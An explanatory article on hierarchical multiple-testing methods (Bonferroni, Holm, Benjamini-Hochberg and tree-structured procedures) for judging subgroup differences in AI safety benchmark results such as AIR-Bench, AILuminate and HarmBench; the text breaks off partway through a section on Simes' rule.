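# Hierarchical multiple testing for subgroup differences in AI evaluation results

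## Why do equal subgroups look different when results are sliced?

Hierarchical multiple testing is a group of statistical methods for testing many hypotheses that form a tree, with broad hypotheses near the top and narrower ones beneath them. The methods limit how many of the differences an analyst reports are false. Statisticians developed them largely for genetics and microbiology, where genes and microbes fall into nested groups. AI evaluation results are now nested in the same way. A developer or auditor runs a model on thousands of test cases, sorts the results by type of harm or type of user, and reports which groups had worse results, some of them only by chance.

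*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a safety evaluation whose categories come from government regulations and company policies. It groups 314 specific risks into 45 broader categories, those into 16, and those into 4. The evaluation has 5,694 prompts, and a second language model grades each response. An *item* is one prompt and its graded response. A *subgroup* is a set of items that share a label, such as all the items about self-injury. The *failure rate* of a subgroup is the share of its items on which the grader marks the response a failure, which here can mean anything short of a refusal. The groups form a *taxonomy tree*. Each broad group is a node, the narrower groups within it are its children, and the groups at the bottom are the leaves.

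Zeng and colleagues report results at more than one level of the tree. Within the category of suicidal and non-suicidal self-injury, the 22 models they tested generally refused prompts about cutting less often than prompts about eating disorders or suicide. A *split* is a report that a node's children differ from one another. The gap may well be real, but the 5,694 prompts average only about 18 for each of the 314 leaves, and all the models answered the same prompts, so an unusually tricky batch on cutting would have lowered many models' refusal rates together.

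Other safety benchmarks use similar slices. *HarmProfile* (2026) divides self-harm into suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. *SafetyFlow* (2025) divides 23,446 prompts into 265 subcategories, an average of about 88 each, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) has a target of 20 examples in each of 20 subcategories.

### Forty equal subgroups

Suppose an evaluation has 40 subgroups of 100 prompts each, and the model's true failure rate is 10% in every subgroup. The true rate is the rate over an unlimited supply of prompts of that kind. The observed rates still vary around 10% because each is measured on a sample of 100 prompts. Their standard error, the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one, is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

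Most subgroups show failure rates between 7% and 13%. But with forty subgroups, the highest and lowest rates are usually a little more than two standard errors from the true rate. The worst subgroup will typically show a failure rate of about 16–17% and the best about 3–4%. One type of harm would then appear to have four times the failure rate of another, even though the model handles both equally well.

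Finer slicing widens the apparent gap between the best and worst subgroups. If the evaluator cuts the same 4,000 prompts into 10 subgroups of 400 instead of 40 subgroups of 100, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, and the observed rates typically run from about 8% to about 12%. Going from 10 subgroups to 40 nearly triples the gap, even though the model and the prompts stay the same.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same effect in audits of model performance across groups of people. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into anywhere from 5 to 150 groups, drew each group's results at random from a known true rate, and repeated this 1,000 times. Every disparity measure they tried, including the gap between the best and worst groups, was too large on average, and the excess grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore look more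 unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even if its true variability were the same for both.

For one of these summaries, the variance between groups, Lum and colleagues derived the size of the excess:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the example of forty equal subgroups, the true variance is zero, so the entire visible spread of about 3 points is sampling error. The correction can also change a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict which people had high incomes, then measured the share of actual high earners it identified. The uncorrected estimates showed a clear disparity in this share by race and by age. After the correction, the data were compatible with zero disparity.

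### Hypotheses and error rates

To decide whether a subgroup's rate reflects more than scatter, an analyst starts from a *null hypothesis*, the statement that there is no difference. For one of the forty subgroups, the null hypothesis could be that the true failure rate is 10%. The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and flags the subgroup when the p-value is 0.05 or less. A true null hypothesis then has at most a 5% chance of being rejected.

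Hemerik (2026) emphasises in *Multiple Testing* that an analyst who does not reject a hypothesis makes no claim, so the lack of a flag does not prove that two subgroups have equal rates. How often a test misses real differences depends on its *power*, the probability of detecting a difference that exists. When there are many hypotheses, Hemerik uses power to mean the expected fraction of the real differences that the analyst detects.

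A 5% risk of a false positive is tolerable for a single test, but 40 tests of true null hypotheses at that level produce 40 × 0.05 = 2 false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the same calculation for 60 tests, which produce three false positives on average.

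Comparing the subgroups with each other produces even more false flags. Forty subgroups make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, which give 39 false flags on average. If an analyst picked out the most extreme pair, with 17 failures against 4, and ran an ordinary test on it, the p-value would be about 0.003. That looks convincing only because the test doesn't account for the analyst having chosen the pair from 780.

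The pairwise tests are not independent, because each subgroup appears in 39 pairs, so the formula for independent tests can overstate the risk of a false claim. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four language models of equal ability, which make six pairs. The chance of at least one false claim was 19% in the simulation, lower than the 26% the formula gives but still almost four times the nominal 5%.

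Analysts commonly use one of two rates to state how much error is acceptable over a *family*, a set of hypotheses they correct together. The *familywise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of making at least one false rejection. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of rejections that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no rejections. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the FDR as a goal for testing procedures.

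When every null hypothesis is true, the FDR equals the FWER. Every rejection is then false, so the share of rejections that are false is one if there are any rejections and is counted as zero if there are none. When some differences are real, the FDR can be much smaller than the FWER, so a procedure that controls only the FDR can detect more of them.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose an evaluator tests five subgroups and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.20. Four are below 0.05. The table compares each p-value with its threshold under three standard corrections, all at level 0.05.

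| p-value | No correction | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05: reject | 0.01: reject | 0.01: reject | 0.01: reject |
| 0.008 | 0.05: reject | 0.01: reject | 0.0125: reject | 0.02: reject |
| 0.028 | 0.05: reject | 0.01: keep | 0.0167: keep, stop | 0.03: reject |
| 0.041 | 0.05: reject | 0.01: keep | keep | 0.04: keep |
| 0.20 | 0.05: keep | 0.01: keep | keep | 0.05: keep |

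The **Bonferroni** correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, and rejects every hypothesis whose p-value is no larger than that. Here it rejects two. The probability of making at least one error is at most the sum of the probabilities of each error, so five tests at 0.01 keep the chance of any false rejection to at most 0.05. Much of the method's appeal is that this holds however the tests depend on one another.

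The Bonferroni correction reduces power. With forty subgroups, the threshold drops to 0.00125, and a subgroup of 100 prompts would be flagged only if its failure rate were about twice the expected rate. Hemerik notes that when the tests have strong positive dependence, the actual FWER falls far below 5% and the analyst loses power unnecessarily. Tests in AI evaluations are often dependent in this way. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists applying Bonferroni to comparisons that share the same items as a common practice.

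**Holm's** procedure keeps the FWER guarantee and recovers some of the power that Bonferroni loses. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 5. If it passes, the analyst compares the next with 0.05 / 4, then the next with 0.05 / 3, and so on until one fails. The analyst rejects only the hypotheses whose p-values passed. In the example, the third p-value, 0.028, exceeds 0.05 / 3 (about 0.0167), so Holm rejects the same two hypotheses as Bonferroni. If the second p-value had been 0.012, Holm would still have rejected its hypothesis, but Bonferroni would not have.

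Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, proved that the relaxation keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose three of the five null hypotheses are true. With probability at least 95%, all three p-values lie above 0.05 / 3. While all three hypotheses remain on the list, the threshold is at most 0.05 / 3, so none of them can pass. The same argument works for any number of true hypotheses.

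Holm concluded that analysts who use Bonferroni should switch to his procedure, because it always rejects at least as many hypotheses and often more. In an example of ten tests with four strong effects, two moderate effects and four true null hypotheses, switching raised the chance of detecting both moderate effects from 44% to 57%.

The Bonferroni and Holm methods often agree in practice. Mandujano Reyes compared all 15 pairs of six real language models on 1,497 shared questions. Five pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after correction with either method.

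The **Benjamini–Hochberg** (BH) procedure controls the FDR. The analyst ranks the p-values again, from smallest to largest, and compares the one in position *i* out of *m* with 0.05 × *i* / *m*. In the example, the thresholds rise in equal steps from 0.01 to 0.05. The analyst finds the largest p-value that meets its own threshold and rejects that hypothesis and all those ranked before it. Here 0.20 and 0.041 exceed their thresholds of 0.05 and 0.04, but 0.028 is below 0.03, so the analyst rejects the first three hypotheses.

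The search runs from the largest p-value downwards, so a hypothesis can be rejected even if its p-value misses its own threshold. Hemerik sets an exercise with the p-values 0.015, 0.025, 0.030, 0.200 and 0.720. The two smallest miss their thresholds of 0.01 and 0.02, but the third exactly meets its threshold of 0.03, so all three hypotheses are rejected. Holm's method would reject none of the five.

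The rising thresholds come from a rough estimate of the false share, which Benjamini and Hochberg explain. If an analyst rejects every hypothesis with a p-value up to some cutoff, the average number of false rejections will be at most *m* times that cutoff. Dividing this by the number of rejections estimates the false share. At a cutoff of 0.028, the estimate is 5 × 0.028 / 3 = 0.047, which is within the limit. At 0.041, it is 5 × 0.041 / 4 = 0.051, which is just over. BH uses the largest cutoff whose estimate is within the limit.

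Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure (BH) to a published trial of two heart-attack treatments, which had reported 15 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. Nine had p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction left three significant results, which did not include the reduction in deaths (p = 0.0095). BH left four, including the reduction in deaths. In their simulations, BH's gain in power over Bonferroni grew with the number of real effects. When all 32 effects tested were real, Bonferroni detected 42% of them and BH detected 65%.

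The original proof assumed independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to a broad class of positively dependent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli also proved that BH remains valid under arbitrary dependence if the analyst first divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. For five tests that sum is 2.28, and the stricter thresholds bring the example back to two rejections.

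These results don't settle the case of pairwise comparisons between subgroups. In *Discovering the false discovery rate*, Benjamini (2010) counted such comparisons among the open theoretical puzzles, although experience had shown that BH keeps their FDR below the nominal level.

### What the guarantees mean for one finding

Readers of an evaluation usually want to know how likely a particular finding (for instance, that the model is worse on prompts about cutting) is to be false, but none of the three procedures gives that probability.

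Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of any false rejection across the whole family. Over many evaluations of forty equal subgroups, at least 95% would produce no flags, and every flag in the rest would be false. So a flag that survives Holm does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being right. Hemerik makes the general point that the 95% applies before anyone sees the results and need not hold among evaluations that produced a flag. How far to trust a given flag also depends on how common real differences are in such evaluations, which the correction does not estimate.

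The FDR guarantee is even easier to misread, because it sounds like a statement about the particular findings a study reports. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a test of whether language models have consistent preferences, describes BH at 5% as a guarantee that, of the *k* findings declared, no more than about 5% are expected to be false. The statistician Ernst Wit had warned against this reading in a comment published with Benjamini's article. The 5% is an average over repeated uses of the procedure, including those that produce no findings. Once the number of findings is known, the expected false share may differ from 5%.

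The average also hides differences within the list. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, reran the original BH simulations and looked only at the last discovery, the one with the largest p-value. In some settings it was false more than 30% of the time, while the FDR for the whole list stayed under 5%. *Generalized Boundary FDR Control under Arbitrary Dependence* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a gene-editing screen in which up to eight of the last ten rejections may be false with the FDR set at 20%. In the example of five p-values, the finding at 0.028 is the last discovery. BH includes it because the list also contains smaller p-values, so an evaluator who plans to act on that finding alone should want more evidence.

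The choice between the procedures therefore depends on how the results will be used. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recommends Holm for confirmatory claims and BH for screening, where a few false positives do little harm if the list is reliable overall. An auditor who will publicly name one harm category as a model's weak point is making a confirmatory claim. A safety team choosing twenty subcategories for closer testing is screening, and will find the false positives during that testing.

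Even after correction for multiple testing, a small p-value doesn't mean the difference is large. With 100,000 prompts in a subgroup, a true failure rate of 10.4% would be easy to distinguish from 10%, but the difference would matter to few people.

### What a flat list leaves out

All three procedures treat the hypotheses as a flat list, but harm categories are nested. Cutting, for example, belongs to self-injury, and a reader wants to know about both. The results of tests at the two levels can also differ. If a category has five subcategories of 100 prompts each, and the true failure rate is 13% in all five, each subcategory's rate is only one standard error above 10% and a test of it will probably miss the difference, while the pooled rate is more than two standard errors above. If instead the failure rate is 20% in one subcategory and 10% in the others, the pooled rate is an unremarkable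 12%, and only a test of the subcategory is likely to find the problem.

An analyst could put both levels on the same list. The AIR-Bench tree has 379 groups over its four levels, which would lower the Bonferroni threshold to 0.00013. Some hypotheses on the list would also be logically related, but the procedure does not use those relationships. If suicide and self-injury prompts have equal failure rates, and self-injury and eating-disorder prompts do too, then suicide and eating-disorder prompts must as well. A flat set of tests can reject the last of these equalities without rejecting the other two, and the results then contradict each other if the reader treats each unrejected equality as true. Holm noted that each kind of logical relationship needs its own analysis, and worked out only the simplest.

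The other option is to correct within each category separately. Benjamini and Yekutieli observed that controlling the FDR in each of several families also controls it across all of them, provided that the families are large and do not consist only of true null hypotheses. Harm categories with three or four subcategories are small families, and some may contain no real differences. If the subcategories were equal within all 45 of AIR-Bench's categories, separate tests at the 5% level could still produce false splits in about two categories on average, and every reported split would be wrong. Tree procedures use the nesting to determine which families to test and how strictly.

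## How are subgroup results of AI systems reported now?

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks with AI companies and academics. It covers 12 hazards, such as violent crimes, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. MLCommons gives each AI system an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, so each system has 12 subgroup results.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) arranges the hazards in a small taxonomy tree. Five are physical, five are nonphysical, and two are "contextual", which means they cause harm only in some settings. Several hazards have narrower parts. Suicide and self-harm, for example, includes suicide, self-injury and disordered eating. MLCommons doesn't grade the three broad groups or these narrower parts. The official test has 1,000 prompts per hazard, compared with about 18 per leaf in AIR-Bench.

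### Grades for each hazard

MLCommons grades a system on each hazard by dividing the system's failure rate by a reference rate. To set the reference rates, it takes the two best-scoring small models with open weights and uses the higher of their failure rates on each hazard. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", a ratio from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair", and anything higher earns "Poor". "Excellent" requires a failure rate of at most 0.1%.

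The grades don't rank a system's hazards by failure rate, because each hazard has its own reference rate. If a system fails on 3% of privacy prompts and the reference fails on 4%, the grade for privacy is "Good". If the same system fails on 2% of hate prompts and the reference fails on 1%, the grade for hate is "Fair", although the system fails less often on hate prompts than on privacy prompts.

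Chance alone can also change a grade. Suppose the reference fails on exactly 1% of prompts for every hazard, and the system's true failure rate is also 1%. On average, the system would fail on 10 of the 1,000 prompts for each hazard, which earns "Good", but 15 failures would earn "Fair" and 5 would earn "Very Good". If the responses are independent, each hazard has about a 15% chance of getting a grade other than "Good". On average, nearly two of the 12 hazards would get a different grade, and the chance that at least one does is 85%.

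The problem is worst for safe systems, because a few failures change their ratio a lot. If the rate is 4% instead of 1%, the chance of leaving "Good" falls well below 1% for each hazard.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this kind of error. They list three major sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, mistakes by the automated grader, and random variation in a system's responses. They consider grader mistakes the largest source and calculate an error band from those alone. The band can span several grades. They argue that the effect on grades is smaller than it looks, because the same grader makes the same kinds of mistakes when it scores the reference models. That argument applies to bias shared by both sets of scores, but not to the sampling scatter in the example above.

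MLCommons' public results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, also warns of "substantial uncertainty", but lists a single overall grade for each system, with no range. The grading rule does not adjust for the number of hazards.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest grading by type of user as well as by hazard, so future versions may have more subgroups. About half the prompts are already written as if by a naive user, and the rest as if by someone who knows something about AI safety. Grading each hazard separately for each type of user would produce 24 subgroups of about 500 prompts each. With rates of 1%, as in the earlier example, about six of the 24 would miss "Good" by chance.

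### Categories behind a single score

By contrast, HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, reports only one score per model for HarmBench, one of its five datasets. HarmBench contains 400 prompts meant to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. It has seven categories by topic, but HELM Safety doesn't report scores for them.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, studied the results of 81 models on 398 of these prompts. They counted a response as a pass only if two AI graders both gave it full marks, and the average failure rate was 33%. The table shows how precisely we could measure a model with that failure rate using the prompts in each category.

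| HarmBench category | Items | Standard error at a 33% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 100 | 4.7 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 5.7 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 5.8 points |
| Illegal activities | 63 | 5.9 points |
| Chemical or biological harm | 56 | 6.3 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 9.4 points |
| General harm | 22 | 10.0 points |

Even if the true rate were 33% in all seven categories, the best and worst observed rates would typically be nearly 20 points apart. Harassment and general harm would have the best or worst rate more often than the other categories because they have the fewest items. A gap between general harm and copyright would have to reach about 22 points to be significant at 5% in a single test, and about 34 points with a Bonferroni correction for all 21 pairs of categories.

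Reporting only the total score avoids false claims of subgroup differences, but it also hides real differences. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain HarmBench results. They fitted statistical models to 80% of the responses and predicted the other 20%, scoring the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when the predicted probabilities are better. The best model with a single refusal ability scored 0.322, compared with 0.255 for a model with a separate ability for each of the seven topics. Two AI systems with the same total score can therefore be weak on different topics.

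However, those weak points may come from the form of the prompts rather than their topic. HarmBench has 199 direct requests, 99 requests placed inside a longer scenario, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. A model with three abilities, one for each form, scored 0.258, almost as well as the model with seven, one for each topic, and it has fewer quantities to estimate. An apparent gap between cybercrime and harassment could arise because one category has more of the long scenarios. To check this, an auditor would need to compare the topics within each form.

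Stewart and colleagues did correct for multiplicity in another part of their study, which looked for individual prompts that favoured one developer's models over equally capable models from another. They simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference and used the largest statistics from the simulations to set the cutoff. This controls the familywise error rate without assuming that the tests are independent, because the simulation covers all the prompts at once.

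Several prompts still passed the corrected cutoff when Stewart and colleagues matched models on overall refusal ability. Most of these findings disappeared when they matched models on ability within the relevant category. The correction adjusted for the number of tests and could not fix a comparison that ignored the categories.

### Category tables in system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has several tables that compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by category. One table covers six categories of risk to users under 18, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. The accompanying text does not give the number of prompts in each category or mention any correction for multiple testing.

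Astra scored higher in all six categories. OpenAI adds that the largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. These two claims need different evidence. If the models were equally safe and the six results were independent, Astra would score higher in all six only 1 time in 64, so this consistency supports an overall improvement even if no single category is conclusive.

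A claim that one category gained the most compares gains across categories. Some category will always show the largest measured gain, even if the true gains are all the same. The difference between two gains is also noisier than a single gain, because it involves four measured rates instead of two. If each rate has an independent standard error of 3 points, the difference between two gains has a standard error of 6 points.

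A large gain in one category may also partly reflect how heavily the prompts in that category targeted the old model's weaknesses. OpenAI built its main set of safety tests, the Production Benchmarks, around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Its jailbreak tests use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and it notes that earlier models are expected to score lower on them because the attacks targeted those models.

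Astra did worse than its predecessor on hate in the table of image tests. OpenAI calls the drop "not statistically significant", without naming the test or giving a p-value in the text. That is less reassuring if there were few prompts. If a model's true failure rate doubled from 5% to 10%, and each rate came from an independent sample of 100 prompts, an ordinary test would miss the change about three times in four. A test corrected for multiple testing would miss it even more often. So an auditor who uses a correction to avoid false alarms should not use a non-significant result to rule out a regression.

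OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests, which covers biological, violence and cybersecurity risks. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions, it contains the true value 95% of the time. Each interval has a 5% risk of missing the true value, so the risk that at least one of the three misses can be as high as 15%. Widening each interval to 98.3% would lower that maximum to about 5%.

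Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a nested structure. Its chapter on harmlessness has sections on harmful requests, child safety, mental health, and bias and integrity, and the mental health section separates suicide and self-harm from disordered eating. In the summary, Anthropic describes the model as performing "comparably" to Claude Opus 4.8 across this broad area, which is a parent node, and reports fewer failed and borderline responses on election integrity, which is one of its descendants. The summary gives no interval or p-value for either claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both published newer cards in the autumn, including the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, respectively.

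Publishers group results into different categories. MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark combines disordered eating with suicide and self-injury in one grade, while OpenAI and Anthropic treat it separately. A model that handled eating disorders badly and suicide well could get an ordinary grade from AILuminate but show a conspicuous gap in a system card. The choice of how to divide the hierarchy comes before any statistical test and limits what the test can find.

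### Which tests belong in one family?

Academic studies of AI systems apply corrections more often than the reports above, but they differ in which tests they correct together, as three studies from 2026 show. Researchers studying sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, put all 166 of their tests into one family and applied the BH procedure, after which 77 remained significant. Researchers studying hidden reasoning, which a model does not show in its answer, treated the tests behind each claim as a separate family. Researchers auditing user-centred bias, meaning differences in how a model treats its users, corrected within each comparison but not across nine domains.

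Numbers from AILuminate illustrate the consequences. Suppose a system fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts for one hazard. A failure rate of 1% would produce 10 failures on average, and the probability of 20 or more at that rate is 0.0033. If the family includes only this system's 12 hazards, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042, so the auditor reports a weakness.

But the public results page lists 15 systems, with 180 hazard grades in total. If the family includes all 180 grades, the threshold falls to 0.00028 and the same result goes unreported, even though the system has not changed.

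With BH, whether the auditor reports a weakness in one company's model could also depend on how its competitors' models performed. In a family of 180, the threshold for the twelfth-smallest p-value is 0.05 × 12 / 180 = 0.0033, which is just high enough for this result to pass. The auditor would report the weakness if at least 11 of the other hazard results had smaller p-values, but might not if the other systems had done well.

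The sycophancy study shows how lenient BH can be in a large family when many effects are real. If its level was the usual 5%, the threshold for the 77th-smallest p-value was 0.05 × 77 / 166, or about 0.023, so a result with a p-value of 0.02 would have passed. In a separate family of ten tests with no other small p-values, the same result would have failed, because the threshold would have been 0.005.

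Treating all the tests as a single large family also controls the FDR for the whole list of findings, but not for each topic. With an FDR of 5% and 77 findings, we would expect around four to be false, on average over repeated studies, and these may not be spread evenly over the topics. If one topic had only five findings, most of them could be false while the overall share stayed at about 5%. A reader who looks only at that topic therefore has much weaker protection against false findings than the overall FDR suggests.

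Grouping tests by claim avoids this, because the error rate is controlled separately for each claim. However, the chance of at least one false finding grows with the number of claims, just as it does with the number of uncorrected tests. In the audit of user-centred bias, a 5% risk in each of the nine domains would give a 37% chance of at least one false finding if there were no real differences and the domains were independent.

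The right family depends on what the reader will do with the results. A company deciding whether to deploy one system needs error control across only that system's 12 hazards, because the other 14 systems are irrelevant to its decision. A journalist looking for the worst of all 180 grades needs error control across all 180. Researchers can easily defend either choice after seeing the results, so they should fix the family and the claims the tests are meant to support beforehand.

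### Tree procedures in AI audits

The researchers who audited user-centred bias recommended hierarchical FDR control for later work. The domains would form one level of a tree and the comparisons within each domain the next, so an auditor would not have to choose between putting every comparison in one family and splitting them into nine unrelated families.

A search of work published up to early December 2026 found this recommendation but no AI audit that had applied a tree-structured testing procedure to its subgroup results. One may exist under another name or among developers' unpublished internal evaluations. In related work, EvalTree arranges a benchmark's items in a tree to look for model weaknesses, and statisticians have audited COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, for differences between overlapping groups of people.

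The data for a first attempt at hierarchical testing are already public. HELM Safety publishes the graders' scores for every model on every HarmBench prompt, and HarmBench supplies the topic and form labels that Stewart and colleagues used. AILuminate would be harder for an outsider to analyse this way because MLCommons keeps the official prompts confidential so that developers cannot train on them.

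## What would make a reported split wrong?

Before running a tree procedure on data like HarmBench's, an auditor has to decide what would count as a false finding. For example, "The model is different on self-injury" could mean several things, each with its own null hypothesis, so it can be true in one sense and false in another.

Suppose an auditor sets a failure limit of 10%, and a model fails on 12% of self-injury prompts and 12% of all other prompts. The self-injury failure rate is over the limit but no different from the rest. If the model instead fails on 8% of self-injury prompts and 5% of the others, the self-injury failure rate is within the limit but worse than the rest.

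### Four null hypotheses

The *fixed-limit null* is that a subgroup's true failure rate is no higher than a limit chosen in advance. A safety team might expect a rate of 8% and set a tolerance of 2 percentage points, which gives a limit of 10%. Results in other subgroups don't affect this test. AILuminate's reference rates work similarly.

The *rest-of-items null* is that a subgroup's rate equals the rate on the items outside it. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) chose a null of this kind for *meval*, a toolbox that checks medical imaging models for differences between patient groups, mainly because it requires fewer tests. Forty subgroups need 40 tests instead of 780 pairwise ones, so the Bonferroni threshold is nearly 20 times as high. Pairwise testing can also compare a group with one that contains it, such as young women with women, and the meaning of that comparison is unclear. Finally, the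 analyst can choose the rest of the items as the comparison group before seeing the results.

When a group is defined by several attributes, meval compares it only with patients who differ on all of them. For example, it compares women under 25 with patients aged 25 or over who are not women, leaving out young men and older women. If a model did worse for women of every age, this test could flag young women even though age made no difference.

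Comparing each subgroup with the rest can also make a subgroup look unusually good only because another one is bad. Suppose five subgroups have equal numbers of prompts, and the true failure rate is 20% in one and 10% in the other four. For each of the four, the remaining prompts have a failure rate of 12.5%, so the rest-of-items null is false for all five subgroups. With enough data, the auditor would report one bad subgroup and four unusually good ones, and none of these reports would count as an error. *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2006) discusses the same problem in genetics, where earlier critics had called such comparisons a "zero-sum game". It also notes that the set of all genes has no complement, so an analyst can't use this null at the root of a tree.

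The *equal-leaves null* for a node is that all the leaves under it have the same true rate. Shao, Bien and Javanmard (2021) use it in *Controlling the False Split Rate in Tree-Based Aggregation* to decide which branches of a tree to split and which to treat as a single group. The null compares the leaves only with each other, so if a model's true failure rate is 30% in every leaf under self-harm, the null is true, however bad that rate is. Rejecting a true null produces an unnecessary split, and the false split rate is the expected share of splits that are unnecessary.

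The *pair null* is that two named subgroups, such as cutting and eating disorders, have equal rates. Rejecting it supports the most specific claim of the four, but only if the auditor named the pair before seeing the results.

The choice of measure matters for all four. When Sutariya and Petersen tested a skin-cancer model, its accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but its AUROC did not. (AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one.) They attribute the accuracy gaps mainly to cancer being more common in some subgroups than in others. A failure rate has a similar weakness because it depends on how many hard prompts a category contains.

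### Does a true null at the parent hold for its children?

In top-down testing, an auditor tests a node's children only after rejecting the node's own null. Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Hypotheses on a tree*, build their method on trees in which a true null at one node makes every null beneath it true. In such a tree, an auditor who stops at a true null misses no real differences below it. A false finding below that node would first require falsely rejecting the node's own null.

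Only some of the null hypotheses have this property. Whether the fixed-limit null has it depends on how the auditor extends that null from a leaf to a category.

| Null hypothesis at the parent | If it is true, are the same kinds of null true below it? |
|---|---|
| No leaf under the node exceeds the limit | Yes |
| The node's pooled rate does not exceed the limit | Not necessarily |
| The node's pooled rate equals the rate on all other items | Not necessarily |
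| All leaves under the node have equal rates | Yes |
| Two nodes have equal pooled rates | Not necessarily |

If no leaf under self-harm exceeds 10%, then no leaf under any of its children does either, because a child's leaves are all among its parent's leaves. The equal-leaves null passes down for the same reason. A null about the pooled rate may not pass down, because an average can be normal when its parts are not.

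Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, make the same distinction for tests on genes and diseases. If the null for a set is that every individual member's null is true, then its truth implies the nulls for all the sets below it in the tree, but a null that compares a set with everything outside it does not have this property. The property also failed when they tested each disease code as a single unit for a link with a genetic variant, because a variant can be unrelated to a broad class of disease as a whole and still be related to one disease within it.

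The auditor can still include pair nulls in a tree by putting them under an equal-leaves null. If all the leaves under self-harm have the same rate, then so does every pair of them. The auditor could first test whether all the self-harm leaves have the same rate, and compare cutting with eating disorders only after rejecting that null.

Rejecting the equal-leaves null at a node doesn't show where the difference lies. Suppose a node has two children. The leaves of one fail on 16% and 4% of prompts, and both leaves of the other fail on 10%. If every leaf has the same number of prompts, both children have a pooled failure rate of 10%. A split at the node is still correct because the leaves differ, but a reader who saw only the pooled rates would think the split was a mistake.

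A rejection near the top of a large tree may also mean very little. Katsevich and colleagues excluded gene sets with more than 100 genes from one simulation because the null hypotheses for such sets are usually false, "but uninterestingly so". AIR-Bench has 314 leaves under its root, and a model is very unlikely to have exactly the same failure rate in all of them.

### Cancellation and dilution

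Suppose a category has five leaves of 100 prompts each, with true failure rates of 20%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 10%, which average 10%. An auditor who first tests whether the category's pooled rate exceeds a 10% limit will usually find no significant excess and stop, without testing the leaf with a failure rate twice the limit.

Collecting more prompts would not help, because the true pooled rate is 10%. The null hypothesis for the category is true, so the auditor is right not to reject it, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that all the leaves are normal.

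Singh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based differential testing using inferential uncertainty for RNA-seq*, describe this problem in trees of RNA transcripts, the different molecules that cells can make from one gene. If two similarly abundant transcripts change strongly in opposite directions between healthy and diseased tissue, their total may hardly change, and a top-down test then stops at the parent. They consider this very likely when an analyst computes a separate p-value for each node from its total. Their method, mehenDi, checks the direction of change in the children and can report a child instead of the group when the children change in opposite directions.

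Dilution is a milder problem, in which one bad leaf among five raises the category's pooled rate only slightly above the limit. More data would help here, because the category's own null hypothesis is false.

Katsevich and colleagues saw how much a top-down method can miss when they searched 3,265 disease codes for links to one genetic variant. A top-down procedure reported one association, BH applied to only the most specific codes reported 20, and a method that tests all levels without starting from the top reported 24. The true links are unknown, so some of the 24 may be false. The top-down procedure also used a stricter significance level at each step, which accounts for part of the gap. Scattered effects may account for more of it, because the 24 associations were spread over 10 of the 22 broad classes of disease, and Katsevich and colleagues had found in simulations that the top-down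 method does poorly when effects are scattered and well when they cluster in one branch.

### How to build a parent's p-value from its children

An auditor can avoid cancellation by testing each leaf first and then combining the p-values. Bogomolov and colleagues mainly use *Simes' rule*, which dates from 1986. The auditor ranks the *k* p-values of the children from smallest to largest, multiplies the one in position *j* by *k* / *j*, and takes the smallest result:

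parent's p-value = the smallest value of p₍ⱼ₎ × *k* / *j*, for *j* = 1, …, *k*

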